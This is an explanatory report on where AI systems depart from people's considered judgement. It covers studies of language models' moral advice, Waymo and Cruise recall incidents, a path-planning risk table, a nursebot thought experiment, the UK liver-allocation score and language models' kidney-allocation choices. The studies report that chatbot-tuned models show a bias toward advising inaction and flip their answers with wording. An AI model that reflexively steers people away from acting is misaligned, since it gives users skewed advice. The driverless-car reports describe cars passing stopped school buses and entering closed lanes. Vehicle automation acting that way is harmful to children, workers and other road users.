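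The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas and found another bias. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice changed when the question was reversed. The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. If someone is on an important call when their roommate needs help, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it. The wording made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points in people, while 404 Media reports differences of 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

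The models had a bias towards "no" that people lack, so they were not simply copying people. The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of this bias. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the version tuned to be a chatbot had strong biases of both kinds. The untuned version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave in ways the company and its users considered good.

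One plausible explanation is that raters judged whether each reply was a good thing for a chatbot to say, rather than what they would do themselves. Advice against doing anything drastic may seem suitably responsible even to a rater who would have acted. The experiment can't confirm this, because turning a model into a chatbot involves more than ratings, including training on example conversations, and the comparison covers a single family of models. The paper's abstract says only that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning".

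These comparisons are also sensitive to small changes in presentation. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral answers, and concluded that earlier findings on the subject did not hold. Cheung and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they deliberately changed the wording and measured the effect.

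A later experiment tested more models with pairs of questions designed to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, describe a driver who has hit a deer and left it badly injured. In one version, a friend who could put the deer down is waiting for the driver's word, and the model must say whether the driver should give it. In the other, the friend is about to put the deer down, and the model must say whether the driver should stop them. Answering "no" to both means letting the deer suffer in the first case and letting it die in the second. Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as omission bias. Across 218 pairs of questions, the rate ran from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small version of Google's Gemma 3, and in each of three families it was lower in the larger model:

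| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12 billion parameters) | 29.8% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8 billion) | 11.0% (70 billion) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% (9 billion) | 16.5% (27 billion) |

These rates would be lower on ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios that divided a panel of five simulated philosophers, and the average rate on those was about 30%, compared with 17% on a random sample of the full set. A model with a low rate can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both questions 22.7% of the time, which is the opposite bias. No people took the test, so we can't tell from it whether the larger models are now closer to human judgement. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, which put the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas to 52 models, found that updating a model didn't necessarily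 bring its choices closer to people's.

Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the instructions. The bias fell, on average, when the model stated a moral principle before answering, but rose when it gave a tentative answer, argued against it and then answered again. They suggest that a model which has already chosen inaction may use the extra reasoning to defend that choice. If so, longer reasoning won't necessarily make a system's judgements more considered.

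### Matching the answers or the reasons

Keswani and colleagues think that training on choices alone is the wrong approach for some decisions. They argue that many people would prefer to delegate to a system that reasons as they would, given enough time and information, and that can report this reasoning truthfully. A system that only matches people's answers may reach those answers through reasoning they would reject, and they cannot tell when it will stop matching.

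To find out whether people want this, the researchers surveyed 150 Americans through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and excluded eight who had finished unusually fast or slowly. The participants read about three equally accurate kinds of AI. The first could not explain how it reached its decisions. The other two explained themselves accurately, but the second's reasoning could feel foreign, while the third was designed to reason like "a thoughtful, informed person".

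Most participants (86.6%) said they could imagine at least one situation in which they would prefer the human-like reasoner. But when the researchers listed 16 specific tasks, a statistically clear majority chose it for only five, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Participants leaned towards the machine-like reasoner for spotting credit-card fraud and fixing software.

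The researchers then asked in more detail about self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes and about allocating kidneys. Over a quarter of participants thought it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter thought it very desirable. More than half also wanted it to correct errors and biases they were prone to. When participants rated how much various qualities would affect their trust, this kind of similarity mattered more in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones, but only by 0.37 points on a scale from 0 to 5. That was the smallest increase among the five qualities tested, compared with 0.80 for clear explanations.

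The survey gives moderate support to the claim that some people care about a machine's reasons. The descriptions probably contributed to this result, since few people would choose "foreign" reasoning over that of a thoughtful person. The results also provide little evidence about divergence. In the ranking question about cars, the researchers defined accuracy as agreement with what the participant would decide given time and information, and told participants that every system was equally accurate. So nobody had to choose between a familiar way of reasoning and a machine that saved more lives by making choices they would reject.

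Mirroring people's reasoning also requires knowing how they reason. Keswani and colleagues accept that people sometimes describe their own reasoning wrongly, and that a language model's account of its reasoning may not match how it produced its answer. They propose showing people a model of their decisions and letting them correct it.

### When the data are accurate

A system trained on human judgements could depart from considered judgement even if the dataset recorded every rater's choice correctly, the reward model predicted new choices without error, and the optimiser exploited no loopholes. The system would do what people would choose under the conditions in which the ratings were collected, which might be a few seconds at the end of a long shift. In an experiment by Ng, Luke and Gawronski, covered by PsyPost, people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive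 to moral norms when judging dilemmas. Ratings collected without that step would accurately record something other than considered judgement.

Hurried drivers who speed act against what they value, and people can do the same when they choose carefully. Keswani and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who sincerely values a range of educational backgrounds but keeps picking graduates of elite universities. A system trained on the manager's decisions would learn the preference for elite universities.

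Designers could give raters more time, ask for their reasons, and discard any answer that changes with the wording. They would then have less data and would be deciding which human judgements to count as mistakes. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, regard deciding which human biases a model should keep as an ethical choice in itself. In the injured deer example, a rater who says "no" to both questions may have been confused by the wording, or may believe the decision belongs to the friend and the driver shouldn't interfere either way. A designer who deletes both answers as an error has taken a side on whether allowing harm is as bad as causing it, which moral philosophers still dispute.

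## Which choices by self-driving cars would people reject?

Most public information about bad choices by driverless cars comes from the United States. A company there that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and explain how it will fix the problem. This is called a recall, though for a software defect the fix is usually an update. Waymo has filed at least five of these reports since December 2025, and in some it explains why its cars behaved as they did.

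Few of the incidents resemble the crash dilemmas that researchers ask raters to judge. In most, the car could have safely stopped or stayed where it was, but it did something else.

### Passing a stopped school bus

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached one from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side.

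A careful driver would have waited, because waiting takes a minute or so and children may run into the road. It is hard to imagine anyone defending the choice not to wait after thinking it over.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the filing for the December 2025 recall. The company had designed its cars not to hold up public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

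The car wrongly classified itself as blocking the bus, which is a malfunction. But it also prioritised moving out of the way over staying still, which looks more like a misspecified goal. A car that really is blocking a school bus should still wait while children are getting off. Waymo's update, installed between 5 and 17 November 2025, corrected the priorities.

The software fault that Waymo blamed doesn't seem to explain every case. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The software came out in August, but Atlanta's schools reported six cases going back to May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, the school district had documented 19 cases by late November. It told CBS News that Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December, after the software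 update (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). NHTSA's November 2026 query into 2,895 Waymo cars is also meant to find out what caused the incidents after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

At least one later case involved a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car went by. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered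 "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, bringing the total to six vehicles.

People were presumably driving the other five vehicles. The Waymo behaved normally compared with what those drivers did that morning, and it waited longer than most of them. But on considered judgement, all six vehicles should have stayed where they were.

This was a malfunction in which the human remote assistant failed, but the designers had chosen to let the assistant's answer determine what the car did. They could have made the car wait until the stop arms folded away, whatever the assistant replied, though it would then sometimes have waited a long time beside a bus with a broken stop arm. A month earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and to state "whether and under what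 circumstances" a car may pass a stopped school bus. An answer would help to separate the passes that Waymo's design allowed from those that it didn't.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that a Waymo passed another Austin school bus on 25 March while children were boarding.

### Keeping the cars on the road

Waymo defended continuing to operate, though it never defended driving past a school bus. On 20 November 2025 the Austin school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) gives the proposed hours as 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused.

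Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November update had improved the cars' performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". According to the recall report, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall.

If Waymo refused because of this comparison, its decision is a good example of the high-level framing. The company would have known that some of its cars might still pass buses, and accepted this because the fleet as a whole did better than the drivers it replaced. A parent in Austin who thought about it carefully could still want the cars off the road at 8 a.m. However, Waymo doesn't seem to have publicly given the district this reason, and it also had an obvious commercial motive to refuse, since the request covered more than eight hours of every school day.

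In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, thinks companies need criteria for deciding whether to keep operating when they have proof that their cars are breaking traffic rules. He adds that Waymo had other options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars.

But Waymo, not its cars, decided to keep operating. A company can deliberately tolerate a fault while trying to remove it, and that doesn't mean its designers endorse each resulting error.

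### Closed lanes and flooded roads

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and entered planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled 3,871 of them, updated the software and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Failing to recognise roadworks is a malfunction, while the wrong priority is a misspecified goal, much like the one in the school-bus recall. Waymo didn't separate the two, so an outsider can't tell which applies to which car.

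The wrong priority is the easier of the two to defend. If traffic ahead brakes suddenly and the lane behind the cones looks empty, the closed lane might be the path with the lowest risk of a collision for a second or two. A careful driver might even use it in an emergency, but wouldn't then carry on at speed through a place where people may be working on foot. Waymo didn't defend the priority, and its update gave construction zones more weight against other hazards.

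The update didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the next set of recall documents that Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. One car also briefly used the shoulder of a freeway to try to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the DMV called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and cited their repeated entry into zones where construction workers were present.

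Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states too. Its recall, filed on 19 November, covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet, and Rivers reports that the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, and Waymo reported no collisions. The DMV was right to judge the choices by the danger they created, because a driver who speeds through roadworks has done something wrong even if nobody is there.

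Another Waymo recall looks closer to a deliberate policy. According to the company's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car that detected a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop. This could be an oversight, or engineers may have reasoned that a car stopping dead on a fast road is likely to be hit from behind and that most puddles are harmless. If so, the cars were following a policy that makes sense for most puddles but goes badly wrong in a flood. The description of the defect doesn't show which explanation is right. In either case, Waymo gave up the behaviour once it saw the results, so it didn't endorse it for long.

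### Losing sight of a police officer

Waymo filed its other November recall because of a crash on 8 May 2026. The fullest account is a summary of the company's filing on a car-news website, AutoSpies (2026). An officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled to a Waymo to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer.

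Any competent driver would have remembered the order to stop, which still applies when a lorry passes in front of the person who gave it.

In *The folly of trolleys* (2018), the political scientist Heather Roff expected driverless cars to rely on a model called a partially observed Markov decision process. A car using this model never has complete information about the road, because its sensors have a limited range and other vehicles block the view. It works from a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the situations it might be in, and updates the belief as new observations arrive. The belief is supposed to contain everything relevant from the car's observations so far.

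A car of this type should barely change its belief that the officer wants it to wait when it loses sight of the officer. Waymo hasn't published how its cars represent hand signals, so we can't say exactly where the software failed. But the failure was probably a malfunction in what the car remembered or inferred, not a result of how it weighed a collision against a delay. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November.

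### Pulling over after a crash

In an older case, the car followed the usually sensible rule of pulling over after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked hard but also hit her. The taxi then tried to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. According to Mission Local's *Cruise robotaxis grounded by DMV* (2023), the DMV found that it had dragged her 20 feet at 7 mph.

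Cruise said that its car had detected a collision and tried to pull over "to avoid further safety issues". Pulling over is good practice after most collisions, since a car stopped in the road may cause another crash. But a careful driver who had just run into someone would not have moved the car before finding out where the person was.

The designers clearly chose the general rule of pulling over after a crash, and most drivers would agree with it. If the car's sensors failed to register that someone was underneath, the car malfunctioned. If the rule required the car to pull over without checking, the rule was badly specified. Calling this an endorsed divergence would require evidence that Cruise had foreseen such cases and accepted them in order to clear the road after other crashes. Cruise didn't claim this. In *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns*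 (Los Angeles Times, 2023), a Cruise spokesperson said the company was looking for ways to improve the car's response to "this kind of extremely rare event".

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. It accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging at first, which Cruise denied.

### How fast to drive past parked cars

In all of these cases the company later treated the car's behaviour as something to correct. Speed is different, because every car has to travel at some speed and no speed is perfectly safe.

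On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a queue of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign on the other side of the street. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

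The car was well below the 25-mph speed limit, but the crash happened only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone, which a car covers in about a second and a half at 17 mph. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA also says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, not from a queue. The agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" under these conditions and plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools.

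Rough arithmetic shows why a few miles per hour matter. Suppose a child steps out 5 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. At 10 mph, the car travels 2.2 metres before it brakes and 1.4 metres while braking, so it stops in time. At 17 mph, it travels 3.8 metres before it brakes, which leaves only 1.2 metres, and it hits the child at about 14 mph.

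Driving past 100 metres of parked cars takes about 9 seconds longer at 10 mph than at 17 mph. Nearly everyone would accept that delay outside a school at drop-off time, when children jump out of cars, but far fewer would accept it on every residential street at midnight. For every street and every hour, the designers have to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in the chance of hitting someone.

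The Santa Monica crash is therefore the most likely of these incidents to have resulted from a deliberate policy. Neither agency has reported that a sensor failed. Perhaps Waymo's engineers considered streets like this one, decided that 17 mph was slow enough, and would decide the same again. Or the car may have failed to recognise that it was driving through a school drop-off, or nobody may have thought about the first few metres beyond a slow zone. Both agencies' preliminary findings leave all three explanations open.

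It is also unclear whether people would reject the choice. An attentive driver at 17 mph might have hit the girl too, perhaps harder. Many people would call 17 mph cautious in a 25-mph zone, but others would expect a driver to crawl past a queue of parents' cars.

### Dividing risk between road users

A car's position in the road involves a similar choice, but here the designers also decide who bears the risk. Software called a path planner makes this choice. Many times a minute, it generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, scores each one and follows the best. Roff thinks the trolley problem is a bad guide to such a system, because the car makes a long series of uncertain decisions rather than one choice with known results. She would rather question the engineers about the objectives they chose. One planner she mentions took account of travel time and passenger comfort, so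 safety was competing with other goals from the start.

Suppose that a driverless car is about to overtake a cyclist on a narrow road while another car approaches. For each person, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the probability that the collision would cause a serious injury. If a path has a 12-in-10-million chance of hitting the cyclist, and half of such collisions cause a serious injury, the cyclist's risk is 6 in 10 million. The table gives invented risks for three paths, as expected serious injuries per 10 million overtakings:

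| Path | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Middle of the gap | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Close to the oncoming car | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

A planner that minimises expected injuries passes close to the cyclist, and so does one that protects only its passenger. Many careful drivers would reject this path because the cyclist bears all of the risk, while only the passenger benefits, by getting home sooner. The close path would be an endorsed divergence if the designers had looked at these numbers and still chosen it because it has the fewest expected injuries in total.

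The disagreement here isn't about risk aversion. Someone who prefers the middle path accepts one more expected injury per 10 million overtakings in order to share the danger more fairly. A designer can include this concern in the objective function. One way is to add up the differences in risk between each pair of people, which come to 12 for the path close to the cyclist, 2 for the middle path and 6 for the path close to the oncoming car. If the planner adds these differences to the total with a weight of w, the scores are:

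- Close to the cyclist: 6 + 12w
- Middle of the gap: 7 + 2w
- Close to the oncoming car: 9 + 6w

The planner picks the path with the lowest score, so it switches to the middle path once w is greater than 0.1. Even a small weight on fairness therefore changes what the car does.

The car could also wait behind the cyclist. If waiting takes 10 seconds and removes the risk altogether, then 10 million waits would take about 28,000 hours of passengers' time and prevent the six serious injuries expected on the close path, or roughly 4,600 hours per injury prevented. Some people will think this is obviously worth it. A planner that counted only injuries would wait behind every cyclist, but it would also never start a trip, because every trip carries some risk of injury.

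Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, at the Technical University of Munich, published a planner of this type in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). It estimates the risk that each possible path creates for everyone nearby, then scores the paths by the total risk, how equally the risk is shared and how badly the worst-off person could fare. It also accounts for who is responsible for the danger and limits the risk that a path may impose. The researchers tested it only in simulation, on about 2,000 traffic situations. The planner makes the trade-offs explicit, but somebody still has to choose how much weight each factor gets, and reasonable people will disagree about that just as they do about caution.

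### How many of these choices were deliberate?

None of the incidents above can be shown to be an endorsed divergence. The company itself described its cars' responses to the school buses, the closed lanes and the officer's signal as errors. Cruise set out to change its car's behaviour, and the reason for the car's speed in Santa Monica isn't known.

Endorsed divergences may still be common, because recall reports don't include them. A company files a recall when it accepts that its cars did something wrong, not when it stands by their choice. Ordinary divergences also usually go unrecorded. If cars pass cyclists too closely ten million times, six serious injuries may result, and regulators will never hear about the other passes.

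Even after a crash, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the car followed its designers' policy. Roff points out that the full calculation is often too difficult, so engineers use approximations, and a car may take a path that isn't the best by its own objective function. To separate policy from error, an investigator would need the paths the car considered, the risks it estimated for each person and the weights the designers chose. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for part of this. For each incident, it requested an explanation of the decision-making and, where the ordinary video was not enough, extra views showing what the car had perceived and planned.

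## Which medical choices by machines would people reject?

Suppose the designers of Thoma's nursebot subtract 1 point from its score for calling a nurse and add 150 for catching an emergency. The robot then calls only when the probability of an emergency is above 1 in 150, or about 0.67%. One night a patient has a symptom that signals an emergency with a probability of 0.5%. Calling would add 0.005 × 150 = 0.75 points on average but subtract 1, so the robot doesn't call.

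Over 10,000 such nights, the robot avoids 10,000 calls and misses 50 emergencies. Under the designers' weights, the avoided calls are worth 10,000 units and the missed emergencies lose 7,500, so not calling scores 2,500 units better. A human nurse with the same information and plenty of time might still call every time.

She may weight the outcomes differently. Calling at 0.5% makes sense to anyone who thinks catching an emergency is worth more than 200 calls. Or she may accept the designers' weights but be more cautious. On Buchak's formula, a person who squares the probability of the better outcome values silence at about −1.5 units and a call at −1, so they call. Any power above about 1.33 leads to the same choice. This takes much less caution than staying in lane does in Thoma's driving case, because here a call removes the risk altogether.

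One could find out which explanation is right by removing the uncertainty. Suppose 200 patients have the symptom and exactly one is having an emergency. Calling for all of them subtracts 200 units from the total and is certain to catch the emergency, which adds 150. A nurse who shares the designers' weights should refuse to make the calls, however cautious she is, because the total is certain either way. If she would still make all 200 calls, she disagrees with the designers about the weights.

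Most nurses would probably make the calls. If each one takes ten minutes, 200 calls use about 33 hours of nursing time, which seems a reasonable amount for catching an emergency. The designers' figure of 150 implies that anything over 25 hours is too much. The robot's silence therefore seems to result from a badly chosen weight.

The answer could change on a ward that is short of staff. If those 33 hours would otherwise have prevented two emergencies in other rooms, a nurse who knew this might accept the robot's silence. But the burden of a call then depends on how busy the ward is, so a robot that assigns every call a fixed penalty of 1 unit will be wrong on quiet nights or on busy ones. The fixed penalty also leaves out slower effects, such as nurses losing practice at spotting emergencies themselves. The patient has less reason than the nurse to accept silence because of a shortage, since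 the patient bears the whole risk of silence and almost none of the burden of a call.

### Three ways to choose who gets a liver

In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, began ranking most adults waiting for a liver by a computed transplant benefit score. Before that, donated livers went to hospitals by region, and doctors there chose patients mainly by need.

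The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that NHSBT considered. A scheme based on need puts the sickest people first. One based on utility favours those who will live longest with the new liver. One based on benefit favours those who will gain the most extra life from it. These goals can pick different people, as some invented figures show:

| Patient | Months alive in the next five years without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
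|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill 50-year-old | 3 | 36 | 33 |
| 65-year-old | 8 | 54 | 46 |
| 30-year-old | 36 | 58 | 22 |

Allocating by need would give the liver to the 50-year-old, by utility to the 30-year-old, and by benefit to the 65-year-old. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) chose benefit, which its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines as how much longer a patient is expected to survive with a particular donated liver than without a transplant. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, two statistical models estimate survival with and without the transplant from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so the ranking of patients is different for each liver.

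The surgeon still decides whether to accept an offer, which may make people more willing to accept the scheme. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found people are more comfortable with AI that assists in health care than with AI that diagnoses and treats on its own. But when NHSBT offers a liver to a named patient, a surgeon who disagrees with the ranking can't give it to another patient.

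### Why younger patients ranked low

The 30-year-old in the table comes last partly because the score doesn't count any years gained after the fifth. If this patient would live another 35 years with the new liver, and the 65-year-old another 12, the transplant would add about 32 years to the younger patient's life and about 11 to the older patient's.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, explains that the designers used a five-year limit because they lacked longer-term data when the scheme began. It also quotes a modelling study which found that the score ranked some older patients above many younger patients with very severe disease, even though those older patients weren't ill enough to join the waiting list.

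That study used the ages and blood results of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, combined with synthetic data. The older and younger patients were equally ill by the standard measures. The score nevertheless predicted that a typical patient aged 60 or over would live 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one, compared with 861 and 1,573 days for a typical patient aged 25 to 49. The median score was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger. The five-year limit made predicted survival after a transplant almost the same for both groups, so most of the difference in the score came from predicted survival without one.

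Those predictions may also be wrong, because the data on survival without a transplant come from people on waiting lists. People leave the data when they get a liver, and doctors don't choose at random who gets one.

A longer window would help younger patients, though perhaps not the youngest. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimates that a transplant adds 4.93 years of life for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.43 years for those aged 30 to 49, 6.30 years for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.67 years for those aged 70 and over. These estimates also cover only a limited period, so they leave out part of what young patients gain.

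In August 2023, agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. Long waits can do a lot of harm even to patients who survive them. One patient, who received a transplant at 39, told the charities about waiting more than three years and becoming too ill to work: "I wasn’t living; I was existing." The score gives no weight to this harm because it counts only time alive.

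### Did the totals improve?

NHSBT could defend the ranking if it saved more life overall, and the early results were good. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation by people involved in the scheme, compared the first two years with the period before. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse.

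The longer record is more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, dated October 2025, reports the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. This was 10% to 11% before the scheme. The yearly figure has since ranged from 6% to 12%, so some years were clearly better than before and at least one was no better. Covid disrupted part of the period and the supply of usable livers changed, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the score.

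### What the reviewers recommended

NHSBT reviewed the scheme in 2025, and the charity PSC Support responded to a draft of the review in *NLOS*. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in patients' twenties or thirties. According to *NLOS*, the reviewers linked these patients' disadvantage to how the score weighted age, and recommended that a revised scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable.

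They also recommended a score based on need, which would include quality of life and other clinical factors as well as the risk of death. Patients could appeal against their priority, and patients and doctors would have a tool to calculate it. The draft acknowledged that nobody yet has a properly validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose.

NHSBT had already updated the score's estimates in October 2022 and, in May 2023, stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. It had also created a separate priority group for people whose long-term liver disease suddenly becomes critical. The Royal Free Hospital says that many of these patients are in their thirties or forties and that doctors would previously have considered them too sick for a transplant.

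The larger redesign will take longer. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 was still based on transplant benefit. PSC Support complained that NHSBT had still not made some previously agreed adjustments after more than five years.

### Does the objection survive the shortage?

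At the end of March 2025, 584 adults in the UK were on the active waiting list for a liver transplant, according to NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*. Any ranking will leave some of them waiting while others get a liver, so a patient who objects only to losing out has no complaint specific to this score.

The charities' objections are more specific. They know that livers are scarce, and they argue that each one should go to the patient it would benefit most over a lifetime, including in quality of life. The shortage doesn't weaken this objection and may strengthen it, because mistakes in measuring benefit matter most when there aren't enough organs.

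Rawls would not have counted patients on the list as competent judges of the scheme, because they stand to gain or lose from the verdict. But the review committee had no place on the list at stake, and it also objected to how the score treated age.

Some doctors have apparently acted on the same view. The score covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury. When a donor dies because their heart stops, the liver goes first to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient. PSC Support calls this a lifeline because it has let doctors help patients whom the score disadvantages. However, these livers carry about twice the risk of failure, according to NHSBT's policy, so some younger patients may have bypassed the queue by accepting a riskier organ.

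The liver score is closer to an endorsed divergence than any of the driving incidents, because NHSBT chose its goal openly, compared it with alternatives in simulations and kept it for years. The five-year limit is the weakest part of that case. It looks like a misspecified goal, since the designers adopted it because they lacked data. Giving priority to a person who will die soon over one who can wait is easier to endorse. A designer could know that the person who waits will have a miserable few years and still think this is the right choice.

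The shortage isn't entirely fixed either, although better ranking can't produce extra livers. Of 727 livers donated after circulatory death in the year to March 2025, surgeons transplanted only 309. In July 2026, draft guidance from NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS, recommended a technique that pumps oxygenated blood through the liver before surgeons remove it. NHSBT estimates that wider use of the technique could allow about 150 more transplants a year.

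### Asking a language model who should get a kidney

The UK liver scheme ranks patients with rarer conditions by how long they have waited, not by expected survival, so the computer randomly sends about one liver in ten to this group. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports that people also like to leave some hard choices to chance, while language models seldom do.

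The researchers gave language models the same choices people had faced in earlier experiments. Each choice was which of two patients should get a kidney. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, how many drinks a day they had before diagnosis, and how many family members depended on them. Nine of the 14 pairs differed in only one of these, and the other five required a trade-off. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

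Like most people, most models gave the kidney to the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Their choices about dependents often differed from people's. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more when only dependents differed, but departed from people's choices when age or drinking differed too.

The second experiment used eight types of patient, who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 human participants compared every type with every other. They generally cared more about age than drinking, but could choose an older patient if the younger one drank frequently and had had cancer. Many models put drinking first. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the rare drinker, regardless of age or health, while the DeepSeek models always chose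 the younger patient.

A rule that never lets one consideration outweigh another can look sensible but fail in awkward cases. Suppose two patients who need a kidney are 69 and 70, and the younger is in much worse health. A rule that gives age absolute priority would still give the kidney to the younger patient. The experiment didn't include this case, since it used only the ages 30 and 70, but the case shows why a system can agree with people about each feature separately and still make choices that they reject.

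In a third set of cases, one patient was sometimes better on every feature. Usually more than 90% of people chose that patient, and the models did too. When the features conflicted, most models often chose the patient whom most people rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to expected years gained and to how many hours a patient would work after the transplant, and less to obesity and waiting time.

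The UK liver score also ignores waiting time for most patients. The British Liver Trust explains that counting waiting time doesn't help with need, utility or benefit. People may still care about it because a queue seems fair, a reason unrelated to how much good the organ does.

### Flipping a coin

Dickerson and colleagues also let the models flip a coin instead of choosing. People used this option in most scenarios. The models rarely did, though Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the others. When the researchers replaced the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", the models rarely chose those either.

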